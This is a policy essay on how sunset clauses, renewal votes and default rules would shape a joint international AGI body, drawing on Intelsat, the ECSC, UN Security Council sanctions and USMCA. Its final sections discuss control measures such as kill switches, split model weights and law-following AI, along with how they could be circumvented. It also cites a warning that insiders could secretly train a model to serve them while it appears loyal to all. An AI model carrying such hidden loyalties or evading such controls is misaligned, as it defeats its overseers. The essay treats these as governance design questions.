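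The agreement also didn't specify how many members had to accept the new arrangements for them to take effect. An American memorandum of November 1968, in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, warned that a single dissenter could block the arrangements if unanimity were required. It suggested a two-thirds vote at the conference, followed by acceptance by two-thirds of the members. According to the memorandum, a government that had objected at every stage could still argue that the result did not bind it, and the best protection was to avoid strong dissent and buy out any member that refused to join.

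In January 1969 sixteen European countries, which had the most to gain from new terms, objected to an American proposal to finish the conference that March. They described the interim arrangements as indefinite and wanted them to continue until everyone had agreed on something better. They also preferred consensus to voting, because they thought members that had invested heavily should not have their money used in ways they opposed. A quick conference would probably have produced a text closer to the American draft.

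### Three years late

The committee delivered its report in December 1968, just in time. The first conference met in February and March 1969 but did little more than set its agenda and procedures and appoint a committee to narrow down the proposals. When delegates met again in February 1970, the target date had passed. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise, and a working group spent most of that year turning it into a draft. Governments agreed on the text in May 1971. Two-thirds of the members had signed by December 1972, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973.

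| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 60.1 per cent at first, and never below 50.5 | No more than 40 per cent, however much it used the system |
| Management | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition that lasted until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed through a set procedure |
| Assembly with one vote per country | None | Assembly of Parties |

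### Why the United States gave up its majority

Under Article XV the United States could have kept its majority by stalling. In October 1967 it instead proposed capping each member at half the votes and requiring a two-thirds majority for all substantive decisions. This conceded less than it appears to, because a member with half the votes could still block any substantive decision, and the system would still have had a single outside manager. The United States eventually accepted much less than it had asked for.

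The United States gave up later influence partly because it had already won the decisions it cared about most. Forethought argues that this was a deliberate trade for speed and early control. The United States wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations, because they suited developing countries and the American military. Intelsat chose them and achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

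The United States also needed other countries' cooperation. Those countries had to build ground stations or let others build them, and each had one vote in the international body that allocated radio frequencies. Breaking the promise to renegotiate would have undermined Intelsat's main political purpose, which was to win friends. The United States also kept some leverage outside the organization. Europe did not have its own launcher until 1979, so France and Germany used an American rocket to launch a regional satellite in 1974.

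The duty to renegotiate probably helped, since it gave the other members a date on which to demand a conference and a text to cite if the United States refused. But it succeeded in a case where the dominant member could accept losing its majority, so it is weak evidence that a similar duty would work where that member had more to lose.

### Rivals, privatization and the difference from AGI

Intelsat's dominance weakened as domestic satellite systems began to compete with it in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. The United States allowed private companies to compete with it from 1984, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988. Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices, and after the Cold War the United States had less reason to use satellites to win over developing countries. In 2001 the members turned the business into a private company. They kept a small intergovernmental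 organization to oversee the company's public duties. One of these duties, the "Lifeline Connectivity Obligation" in the amended *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, protects countries that depend heavily on the company's satellites.

Even if the United States had kept its majority in 1973, it would have controlled an organization that was losing its monopoly. A joint AGI body might have no rivals, especially if its AI helped it extend its lead. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects its dominance to grow.

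The United States also could not have used Intelsat's satellites to force the other members to obey it. It could have annoyed France, for example, with high prices or the wrong kind of satellite, but armed forces built separate systems for their secrets. AGI, by contrast, could bring large advantages in cyberattacks, intelligence and weapons research. If one member controlled it when the interim term ended, the others might have little left to bargain with.

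### Fifty years of coal and steel

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded the ECSC with the Treaty of Paris in 1951. Armies depended on coal and steel, so putting both under a common authority would make it harder for France and Germany to prepare for another war against each other. The treaty took effect on 23 July 1952, and Article 97 gave it a term of fifty years. Pescatore, a former judge at the Court of Justice of the European Communities, recalled in *The ECSC Treaty, origin and model of European unification* (2002) that people at the time regarded this term "almost as an eternity".

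The ECSC lost its separate institutions long before its treaty expired in 2002. In 1957 the same six countries founded the European Economic Community, which covered most of the rest of the economy and had no end date. From 1967 the two organizations shared a Council and a Commission, and the Commission replaced the ECSC's own executive, the High Authority.

By 1991 members had to decide whether to let the treaty expire in 2002 as planned. The British government would have preferred to end the ECSC immediately, according to Hansard (1991), but accepted the European Commission's view that the treaty should expire on schedule, with less intervention in the two industries until then. The ECSC's Consultative Committee, which represented producers, workers, consumers and dealers, also wanted the treaty to last until 2002. CORDIS's *ECSC views on the future of the ECSC Treaty* reports that the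 committee voted 49 to 1, with 11 abstentions, to keep the treaty's essential elements. Changing the expiry date would have required every member's ratification, so keeping the date set in 1951 was an easy compromise. Members gradually moved the ECSC's work into the wider Community over the next decade.

### Where the money went

The ECSC held about €1.6 billion raised through levies on coal and steel products. *The expiry of the ECSC Treaty* (Pappalardo) describes how EU leaders decided in 1997 that income from these reserves should pay for research useful to the two industries. In February 2001 they signed a protocol to the Treaty of Nice that would transfer all the ECSC's assets and liabilities to the European Community on 24 July 2002, the day after the treaty expired.

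Irish voters rejected the Treaty of Nice in June 2001, and it was still not in force when the ECSC expired. Without the protocol, the money would revert to the member states. Their governments therefore agreed in the *Decision of the Representatives of the Governments of the Member States* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 2002) that the Commission would manage the money on their behalf until the transfer could take place. The income would go only to research, with 27.2 per cent for coal and 72.8 per cent for steel. Ireland approved the treaty in a second referendum, and it took effect in February 2003.

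The members had known the expiry date for half a century and agreed on what to do with the money, but they still needed a stopgap. Low interest rates eventually left the fund with too little income to sustain the research programme, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Winding-up of the European Coal and Steel Community nearly completed as planned*.

### An end or a transfer?

When the ECSC treaty expired, the body's responsibilities mostly passed to the European Community. The Community took over the ECSC's agreements with other countries under a decision that the Council adopted only four days before the expiry. The Commission could also still punish companies for breaking the old treaty. In 2011 the EU's highest court upheld fines of €10 million on ArcelorMittal Luxembourg and €3.17 million on ThyssenKrupp Nirosta (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice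 upholds the Commission's decisions fining ArcelorMittal Luxembourg*, 2011). The judges reasoned that the successive treaties formed a continuous legal order, so conduct from before July 2002 could still be punished.

When the Coal and Steel Community's treaty expired, the Commission did lose its special power to set steel production quotas in a "manifest crisis", which it had used from 1980 to 1988. The Consultative Committee also closed, and the EU's Economic and Social Committee took over its work. Powers like the quota power would probably have survived longer if removing them had required a treaty amendment.

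The ECSC is one of very few organizations that researchers classify as having expired, but its expiry was unusually easy. The same governments ran the successor through the same institutions, so no member lost influence when the treaty ended. The governments might have found it much harder to let the ECSC expire without a wider Community to take over its work.

The six founders of the European Coal and Steel Community also created Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, in 1957 to promote nuclear power, but they gave its treaty no end date. Euratom uses the EU's institutions but is legally separate, and its treaty still calls for the "speedy establishment and growth of nuclear industries". Some members now oppose nuclear power. Austrians voted in 1978 against starting up their only nuclear power station, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. In a declaration attached to the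 Lisbon Treaty of 2007, Germany, Austria, Ireland, Hungary and Sweden called for a conference to update the Euratom treaty, but the members have not held one.

An end date would have made Euratom's members decide what they still wanted from it. It would also have given opponents of nuclear power a chance to refuse to renew it, even though Euratom does work that nearly everyone wants, such as checking that nobody diverts nuclear material from civilian use.

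### Why governments choose fixed terms

Fixed terms are much more common in treaties generally than in the charters of international organizations. In *The Continent of International Law*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos reports on a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection. The typical agreement had a finite duration, as did over 80 per cent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. However, the average agreement did not create an intergovernmental body, so the figures mostly describe other kinds of deal, such as agreements to sell surplus grain.

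Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, argues that a fixed term can work as insurance. If a government fears that events will make a permanent agreement work against it, it may refuse to sign, or sign and later break the agreement. A fixed term limits how much the government can lose, which makes it easier to join and to comply until the end. In her sample, governments used fixed terms more often where the future benefits of an agreement were especially uncertain.

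*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) gives the 1962 International Coffee Agreement as an example. The agreement supported the price of coffee by limiting exports, and each exporter's quota also determined its voting weight. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African countries expected their production to grow and wanted more flexible terms. A limited duration made the agreement acceptable to both sides. The parties revised the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and by 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. Intelsat's founders also used a limited term to settle a similar dispute about votes.

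Fixed terms may also make negotiations faster. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models cooperation in two stages, in which states first bargain over a deal and then repeatedly decide whether to keep to it. States that expect a long relationship have more reason to comply, because cheating today puts future benefits at risk. But they also have more reason to hold out for better terms. Suppose a better fishing quota would earn a country an extra $10 million a year, but holding out for it would delay the deal and cost the country $60 million. Holding out would not be worthwhile under a five-year agreement, where the gain is $50 million, but it would be under a fifty-year one, where the gain is $500 million before discounting future earnings.

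In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2014) tested whether fixed terms shorten negotiations, using a random sample of agreements. Agreements without a fixed term took about twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term. The fixed term may not explain the whole difference, because governments may also prefer permanent agreements for subjects that are harder to settle.

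Intelsat's founders signed the interim agreement in August 1964, six months after the first meeting between the United States, the European bloc, Canada, Japan and Australia. The definitive text took 27 months from the opening of the first conference, though many more governments took part and the United States was in less of a hurry. The delay did much less harm because Article XV let the satellites keep operating under the old rules while the governments argued about the new ones.

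## Renewal votes and the reverse veto at the UN Security Council

Intelsat's old terms stayed in force while its members argued about new ones, and this favoured the United States. The UN Security Council has a longer record with default rules of this kind. Some of its measures continue until it votes to end them, while others lapse unless it votes to renew them. Either decision needs at least nine of the fifteen votes, and because it is not procedural, any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. A single permanent member can therefore use its veto to keep a measure with no end date in force or to end one that needs renewal.

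### Iraq's open-ended sanctions

In August 1990, days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council imposed a near-total trade embargo to make Iraq withdraw. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out early the next year. That April the Council decided to keep most of the embargo in place until it agreed that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. It promised regular reviews but set no end date, so the embargo continued unchanged unless a review led to a new decision.

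By the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease the sanctions, which had impoverished ordinary Iraqis. The United States refused, with British support. In 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that the sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. The Council let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine, but it did not lift the general embargo until May 2003, after the United States and Britain had invaded and overthrown the government.

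The international lawyer David Caron analysed this problem in 1993. He used the term "reverse veto" for a permanent member's power to block the end of a resolution (Galbraith, 2015, *Ending Security Council Resolutions*), and he concluded that resolutions do not expire naturally when circumstances change. Unlike the ordinary veto, which stops the Council from acting, the reverse veto lets a great power continue an action that most of the Council may no longer support. Galbraith adds that the reverse veto also protected the resolutions on the 1991 war from repeal, and the United States later cited them as legal grounds for invading Iraq.

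Caron proposed that each resolution include its own voting rule for ending it. A large majority of the Council, say ten of the fifteen members, could then lift an embargo even if a permanent member objected. This would have given the ten elected members more influence over how long a measure lasted. But the permanent members would have had to accept the rule when the Council adopted the resolution, and those that most wanted the measure had little reason to do so.

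### Twelve-month terms

The Council instead began to put end dates on sanctions, often after twelve months. In May 2000 it imposed a one-year arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which were at war, and let it lapse the next year after they made peace. In March 2001 it imposed some of its sanctions on Liberia for a year and said any extension would depend on Liberia's compliance. The sanctions it imposed on North Korea and Iran from 2006 still had no end date, although a 2002 article that Galbraith cites had already described "the end of unlimited sanctions" in the Council's practice.

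A twelve-month term removes the reverse veto but lets any permanent member end the measure by vetoing its renewal. In August 2023 Russia vetoed the renewal of sanctions on people accused of obstructing Mali's peace agreement, and the sanctions lapsed, as Mali's military government had requested. Renewal also needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, so seven members can end a measure by abstaining. The arms embargo on South Sudan was renewed in May 2025 with exactly nine votes.

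Renewal votes have become riskier as the permanent members have grown more divided. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) counts 47 vetoes on 37 drafts between 2015 and 2024, compared with 36 on 30 drafts in the previous 25 years. Lapsed measures are also hard to replace. Crisis Group's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions* reports that the Council set up eleven new sanctions regimes in the 1990s but only four in the most recent decade the paper covers. Short terms made more sense when members could expect to agree on a replacement if they needed one.

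### Trigger terminations

Galbraith recommends a third possibility, which she calls a trigger termination: a clause that lets somebody other than the Council end all or part of a resolution. The clause has to settle who can trigger the termination, what standard they must apply and how long the termination takes. In 1999, for example, the Council decided that certain sanctions would end once the Secretary-General reported that the Taliban had handed over Osama bin Laden. This strict standard gave the Secretary-General little discretion.

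A trigger can help a resolution pass, because a doubtful permanent member knows it will not be stuck with the result. It can also affect how states carry out the resolution. If any two permanent members could end an authorization to use force, the states doing the fighting would have reason to listen to permanent members' complaints. An end date gives doubtful members some of the same influence, but only as a renewal vote approaches.

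The design has risks, some of which Galbraith discusses. If a trigger ends an authorization to use force sixty days after it is pulled, the states using force might escalate to achieve their aims within that time. And if a single state can pull the trigger, it can override all the others. Galbraith thinks such clauses are lawful if they protect sufficiently against arbitrary use, and she generally prefers to require the agreement of more than one state.

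### The Iran deal reverses the default

In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of July 2015, Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. Iran was unlikely to accept a deal that left the existing sanctions in force, because the United States could then have used its reverse veto to keep them indefinitely.

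Resolution 2231 solved this by ending the old sanctions and providing for their automatic return, known as "snapback". It works as follows:

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another. The JCPOA expects that state to go through a dispute procedure first, which takes up to 35 days unless the participants extend it.
2. A period of thirty days begins. If the state withdraws its complaint in that time, the process stops.
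3. The Council can vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. Any permanent member can veto this resolution, including the one that complained.
4. If the Council does not adopt such a resolution, six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The third step is unusual because the Council votes on whether to keep the relief, not on whether to restore the sanctions, so Russia and China cannot protect Iran with a veto. In August 2015 President Obama told Americans that their country could trigger snapback "on our own", as Galbraith notes. All fifteen Council members supported the resolution, and none questioned the legality of the clause.

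Snapback also had an end date of 18 October 2025. If nobody used it by then, the resolution would expire and the old sanctions would end permanently.

The United States was the first to try to start the process, in August 2020. It had left the deal in 2018 but argued that it was still eligible because Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen members disagreed, and the Council's presidents took no action. The clause set a low standard for a complaint but did not specify whether a state that had left the deal could still make one.

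### August and September 2025

On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council that Iran was not keeping its commitments. By then Iran was enriching uranium far beyond the deal's limits. Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June, and Iran had largely stopped cooperating with international inspectors. The three governments had offered to postpone the October deadline if Iran met conditions that included restoring inspectors' access and resuming talks. They had little time to wait, because a complaint made after mid-September might not have completed its thirty days before the deadline.

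On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to continue the relief, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining. China and Russia then proposed extending the whole arrangement by six months, until 18 April 2026, to allow more time for diplomacy. Their draft welcomed a recent agreement between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The draft failed by the same margin on 26 September, and the thirty days ended the following night.

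Neither draft came close to nine votes, so the Western permanent members did not need to veto either one. The outcome still depended on the default, because under the Council's normal procedure the three European governments would have had to propose new sanctions, and Russia and China would almost certainly have vetoed them.

### A dispute over whether the sanctions exist

Russia, China and Iran say that the snapback never took effect. One argument is that the European governments had lost the right to use it. A letter circulated at the United Nations (2025) claimed that the American withdrawal, followed by Europe's failure to keep its own commitments, amounted to a material breach of Resolution 2231. It also argued that a complaining state first had to exhaust the deal's dispute procedure. The other argument is that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, which ended the whole matter.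 Russia made this argument at a Council meeting in March 2026, according to the United Nations transcript.

The second argument depends on the first, because the resolution would expire in October only if nobody had validly used snapback before then. The complaint about European conduct is more serious. Iran was keeping to the deal when the United States left, and it lost much of the economic benefit it had been promised. But the resolution requires only that a participating state "believes" another has significantly failed to perform, and the Europeans had good grounds to believe this by 2025. They seem to have the better case on the text, though no court has ruled on the question.

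Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how this dispute has made the sanctions hard to enforce through the UN. The Council has a committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to support it. The committee works by consensus, and it has no chair because Russia and China deny that it exists. In March 2026 the United States, which held the Council's presidency, put a briefing on the committee's work on the agenda. Russia forced a vote and lost 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions, because permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions. Russia and China could still obstruct the committee itself. In April they opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected the candidates for the panel.

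Little had changed by September, when the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council over its nuclear non-compliance. At a Council meeting the next day, Britain called for the prompt appointment of a chair and experts, and Russia's ambassador replied that Moscow "won't allow sanctions on Tehran to be reimposed under any circumstances" (The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026)). The European Union and the United Kingdom have applied the restored sanctions through their own laws. Snapback therefore prevented Russia and China from blocking the legal restoration of sanctions, but it could not make them apply those sanctions.

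### North Korea: the monitors end and the sanctions stay

The Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, and gave them no end date. In 2009 it created a panel of experts to investigate violations, but the Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year.

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April. It had been investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, which gave Russia a reason to want it closed. Russia said that the sanctions were out of date and that it would have supported the panel if the Council had agreed to put the sanctions up for regular renewal too.

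Russia could end the panel alone but not the sanctions, because the United States, Britain or France would veto any resolution to lift them. North Korea therefore remains under sanctions that Russia and China barely enforce, and the UN has lost its main source of independent evidence about violations. South Korea, Japan, the United States and eight other countries set up their own monitoring team in October 2024, but it does not report for the Council as a whole.

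The panel was the weaker part of the arrangement because only the panel had an end date. If a charter gives an organization a permanent mandate but makes its inspectors seek renewal every year, a member that wants less scrutiny can refuse to renew the inspectors. It would be safer to give the organization and its inspectors the same term, or to keep the inspectors in place for as long as the activity they monitor continues.

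### The interim force in Lebanon

The United Nations Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) shows how long a temporary mandate can last. The Council created the force in March 1978, after Israel invaded southern Lebanon, with an initial mandate of six months. The Council then kept renewing the mandate for more than 47 years, through several wars that the force could not prevent.

In August 2025 the Council extended UNIFIL a final time, until 31 December 2026, and gave it a year after that to withdraw. The United States and Israel had pressed for the mission to end, accusing it of failing to stop the armed group Hezbollah from building up its weapons in southern Lebanon (Naharnet's *UN reaffirms support for force in southern Lebanon* (2026)). The vote was unanimous, but the other members had little choice, because an American veto of the renewal could have ended the mission much sooner.

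A new war between Israel and Hezbollah began in March 2026, and Lebanon asked the Council to let UNIFIL stay longer. By late August, a limited extension had "strong" but not unanimous support, and the American ambassador had not said yes or no, according to Naharnet's *'Strong support' at UN to extend UNIFIL for limited period* (2026). On 20 November, *6 weeks before UNIFIL exits Lebanon, Security Council backs mission* (Kossaify, 2026) reported that Lebanon was still asking for a UN successor force. All fifteen members had just reaffirmed their support for UNIFIL, but the Council's president would not say whether that support extended beyond December.

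At the end of November there was still no agreement on a replacement. *Lebanese Officials Support Extending UNIFIL Deadline Beyond December* (Ditz, 2026) describes efforts to keep some or all of the troops in place for part of 2027, which would extend the mandate in effect, though not formally. Lebanon's president and prime minister both support the idea. The year allowed for withdrawal makes this easier because the troops can lawfully stay while they leave, but it is a separate question whether they can also keep patrolling.

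The Council kept renewing UNIFIL's mandate even when the force failed to keep the peace. It ended the mandate only when a permanent member wanted it to end and was prepared to bargain hard. If the mandate had been open-ended from the start, France or any other permanent member could have kept the force in Lebanon against American wishes, although the United States could still have withheld its share of the funding.

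### The North American trade agreement

The United States has also used a default rule as leverage over trade. When it renegotiated its trade agreement with Mexico and Canada during President Trump's first term, it reportedly wanted the new one to expire after five years unless all three countries agreed to continue it (International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The U.S.-Mexico-Canada (AKA the New NAFTA) Trade Deal* (2018)). Businesses would have struggled to plan around such a short term, and the negotiators agreed on a milder version of the clause.

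The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) took effect on 1 July 2020. Under Article 34.7 (International Trade Administration, 2023), it ends after sixteen years unless each country confirms that it wants another sixteen. The first review comes after six years. If a country refuses to extend at that review, the agreement continues, but the three must meet every year until they all agree to extend it or the original term runs out. Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* calls this requirement unusual among modern trade agreements.

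The first review took place on 1 July 2026. Mexico and Canada agreed to extend the USMCA, but the United States did not. Its trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the agreement "is not renewed" but remains in force while the countries discuss its shortcomings and American trade deficits (USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026)). The agreement will expire on 1 July 2036 unless all three leaders confirm an extension in writing.

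Refusing to renew did the United States very little harm, because its exporters kept all their existing rights. It also kept pressure on the other two countries, whose economies depend far more on the agreement. White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) reports that the United States had already held two rounds of separate talks with Mexico and scheduled a third, but had not begun detailed negotiations with Canada. Any of the three can also leave on six months' notice, which gives the United States a second source of leverage. But leaving would disrupt American companies too, so refusing to renew is the more credible threat.

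The ten-year delay is sensible because it gives governments and companies years to find a compromise or prepare for the USMCA to end, whereas a Council measure may end within weeks if its mandate is not renewed. The drawback is that a member can refuse to extend the agreement every year without facing the consequences until 2036.

### Counting votes in the Forethought draft

Forethought's draft for a joint AGI body has no renewal vote, but if the members added one, the draft's voting shares would make the default important. Votes are proportional to equity, and major decisions need a two-thirds majority. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them. The draft reserves 10 per cent for countries in good standing and lets other countries and companies buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

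Assume first that every share carries a vote. The table compares the two defaults, with the same two-thirds threshold for either decision.

| | Mandate continues unless two-thirds vote to end it | Mandate lapses unless two-thirds vote to renew it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the US keep it going alone? | Yes | No |
| Can the US end it alone? | No | Yes |
| Can all the others together keep it going? | Yes | No |
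| Can all the others together end it? | No | Yes |

If the mandate continues by default, the United States can block any attempt to end it, which is the same kind of reverse veto it had over the sanctions on Iraq. If the mandate lapses by default, the United States cannot renew it alone but can end it alone by vetoing its renewal, as Russia did with the panel on North Korea.

Together, the others have the same powers as the United States in the table, because 52 and 48 per cent are both between one-third and two-thirds. But the United States can use its votes as one block, while the others would have to stay united. It would also need few allies, since the support of all eight other founders would give it 67 per cent, just above the two-thirds threshold. If those eight held equal shares of about 1.9 per cent, losing one would leave it short unless another shareholder joined.

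A mandate that lapses unless renewed is probably better for members who fear that the United States will entrench its control, since the United States would have to win their votes again at each renewal. But this rule would also let the United States threaten to end the body unless other members accepted new terms. Members who worry more about an American exit might prefer a mandate that continues by default, but then they could not end it over American objections.

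These results depend on which shares count. The draft gives companies no vote and does not specify what happens to the votes their shares would otherwise carry. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and those shares were excluded from the total, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 per cent. It could then pass any major decision alone, including renewal. The same would be true before any of the 23 per cent had been sold, if unsold shares did not count.

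The United States would lose this supermajority if other countries bought just over one of the 23 points, because it would then hold 52 out of slightly more than 78 voting points, which is below two-thirds. The draft does not make clear whether the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing would carry votes, because it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and not all of these countries would be members. If those shares carried no votes either, and companies held all 23 points, the American share of the vote would rise to 52 out of 67, or 77.6 per cent.

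Two gaps in the treaty text could make a renewal vote an even weaker check. The list of major decisions does not include renewal, so unless the members added it, a simple majority would be enough, and the United States could renew the mandate with its 52 per cent. The text also omits the summary's requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree to major decisions.

With nine founders, that rule would require six of them to agree, so the United States could not renew the mandate alone, however many votes it held. If the mandate lapsed by default, any four founders could end it, even four with only 7.5 per cent of the votes between them. If it continued by default, the same four could keep it in force against everyone else.

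## Would such limits bind a body that controls the most capable AI?

International organizations have depended on their members for money, staff, soldiers or cooperation, and charter limits have mostly held where members could withhold them. A body that controlled the most capable AI might come to need its members much less. Some people conclude that no treaty could restrain it. Others think limits could hold if the members kept physical control of the machines that run the AI. Strict limits could also, arguably, make everyone less safe.

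### A body that can do without its members

Sceptics argue that earlier limits worked because international bodies depended on their members. The UN, for example, needs its members' money for peacekeeping and their cooperation to enforce sanctions. A body with superintelligent AI might earn its own income, do its own work and defend its own buildings. If it became a de facto world government, a member that stopped paying might lose its share of the benefits without constraining the body. A court could still declare an act void, but nobody could enforce the ruling.

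The body might also need fewer people. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a leader who wants to seize power needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse. "AI henchmen", the paper's term for AI agents that care only about their boss's interests, would remove this check.

They give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Under American law the prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, there would be no warden to sue, and the state itself might be immune. International organizations are normally immune too. They can waive the immunity of an official who commits a crime, but that would achieve nothing if an AI agent had acted instead of an official.

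This argument is strong for a body that no longer needs its members, but a new one would still depend on them for chips, electricity, land and money. Nobody knows how long that dependence would last. The members' governments would also sit on the body's board, so it would not be fully separate from them. One member using the body against the others seems at least as likely as the body defying all of them.

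In that case the text would matter more, because the other members would have to agree quickly that someone had broken the rules. A precise rule makes this easier. But the IMF's members openly broke one without a penalty, so a clear text is useful mainly to governments that can still respond to a breach.

### Dividing control of the machines

Several proposals try to preserve the members' leverage by technical means. In the summary of its plan, Forethought puts half the data centres in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. Forethought says both measures are meant to stop the United States from taking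 full control once AGI exists. Yet the draft treaty that governments would sign includes only the division of computing power, not the kill switches or the split weights.

Bostrom describes a more exact version, intended to protect foreign investors in an American AGI company. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed four messages, the machines would shut down once six countries stopped signing. The scheme resembles a mandate that lapses unless members renew it, with the default built into the equipment.

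Choosing how many countries must agree to stop the machines raises the same problems as choosing a voting rule. If any one country could stop them, it could use that threat to extract concessions from the others. If six had to act together, the United States could prevent a shutdown by winning over three of the other eight.

Location is a further weakness, because half the computing power would be in the United States, under American guard, and a government that controlled the buildings might find a way around the switch. The other founders would still have their own half, but it would help them only if they could run the model without American consent.

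A switch also wouldn't stop somebody who had taken a usable copy of the weights from running the model elsewhere, even if the members shut down every official data centre. Splitting the weights makes theft harder, but a model has to be unlocked to run, so splitting protects a stored copy better than a working one. Neither measure addresses know-how. The engineers who built the first model could probably build another, and many of them would work for American companies.

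Finally, using the switch would hurt the members themselves once their hospitals, banks and armies relied on the AI. A shutdown could then do more damage than the breach it was meant to punish. The threat would therefore be most credible in the early years, when the body was least dangerous.

Even so, these safeguards seem worth having, because a government planning to seize the project could not count on success. The safeguards would do much less to prevent gradual change that most members welcomed. ESA's members moved into defence together, and dividing keys among them would not have prevented it.

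### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Another safeguard would work through the AI itself. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, to refuse illegal orders, so that they are loyal to their employers only within the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an assessment of the proposal, notes that it rests on long-standing legal doctrine about human agents, who must also obey the law while serving someone else. The AI should treat obeying the law as a duty, not just weigh the chance that its employer will get caught. Older proposals assumed that programmers would have to translate laws into code, but current AI can read and reason about laws in ordinary language.

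Developers could add a joint body's charter to the laws that its AI must follow. If the charter banned work on weapons and the board asked for a missile guidance system, the AI would refuse, even if all nine governments had voted for the project. WHO's Legal Counsel warned members that they were about to exceed the organization's powers but could not stop them, and they went ahead. A joint body would find it much harder to ignore a refusal by the AI that does most of its work.

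Someone must still decide what the charter means. An AI that relied on its own reading might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer that the AI predict how a court would rule, but they acknowledge that many rules binding a government never reach a court. That problem is worse for international organizations, which seldom face a judge. An AI that followed *Certain Expenses* would also presume an act lawful if it was appropriate to one of the charter's purposes, so it would hardly ever refuse to act under a purpose as broad as "beneficial AGI".

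If the board settled doubtful cases, the AI would restrain the staff but not the board. Forethought expects the board to have this authority by default. O'Keefe and colleagues raise a similar problem in the United States, where the president can interpret the law for the executive branch. They leave open whether Congress could require AI agents to reject an interpretation he had adopted. If a court had this power instead, a single judge could change the behaviour of every AI agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of judges chosen at random from around the country should hear such disputes first. A joint body could do the same with judges from different member states.

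*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may not cover actions that become harmful only when AI takes them at great speed or scale. For example, a person who reads public posts about politics does no harm, but an AI that reads everyone's posts and compiles a file on each author is running a surveillance programme.

Even if the model specification forbids loyalty to one country or person, the AI might not follow it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that insiders could secretly train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. The other members would therefore need to inspect the model's training as well as its specification.

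### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A 2026 dispute in the United States offers some evidence on whether a government will accept limits on how it uses AI. In 2024, the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, began using the AI company Anthropic's model Claude in connection with military operations, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

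Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. The government had also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

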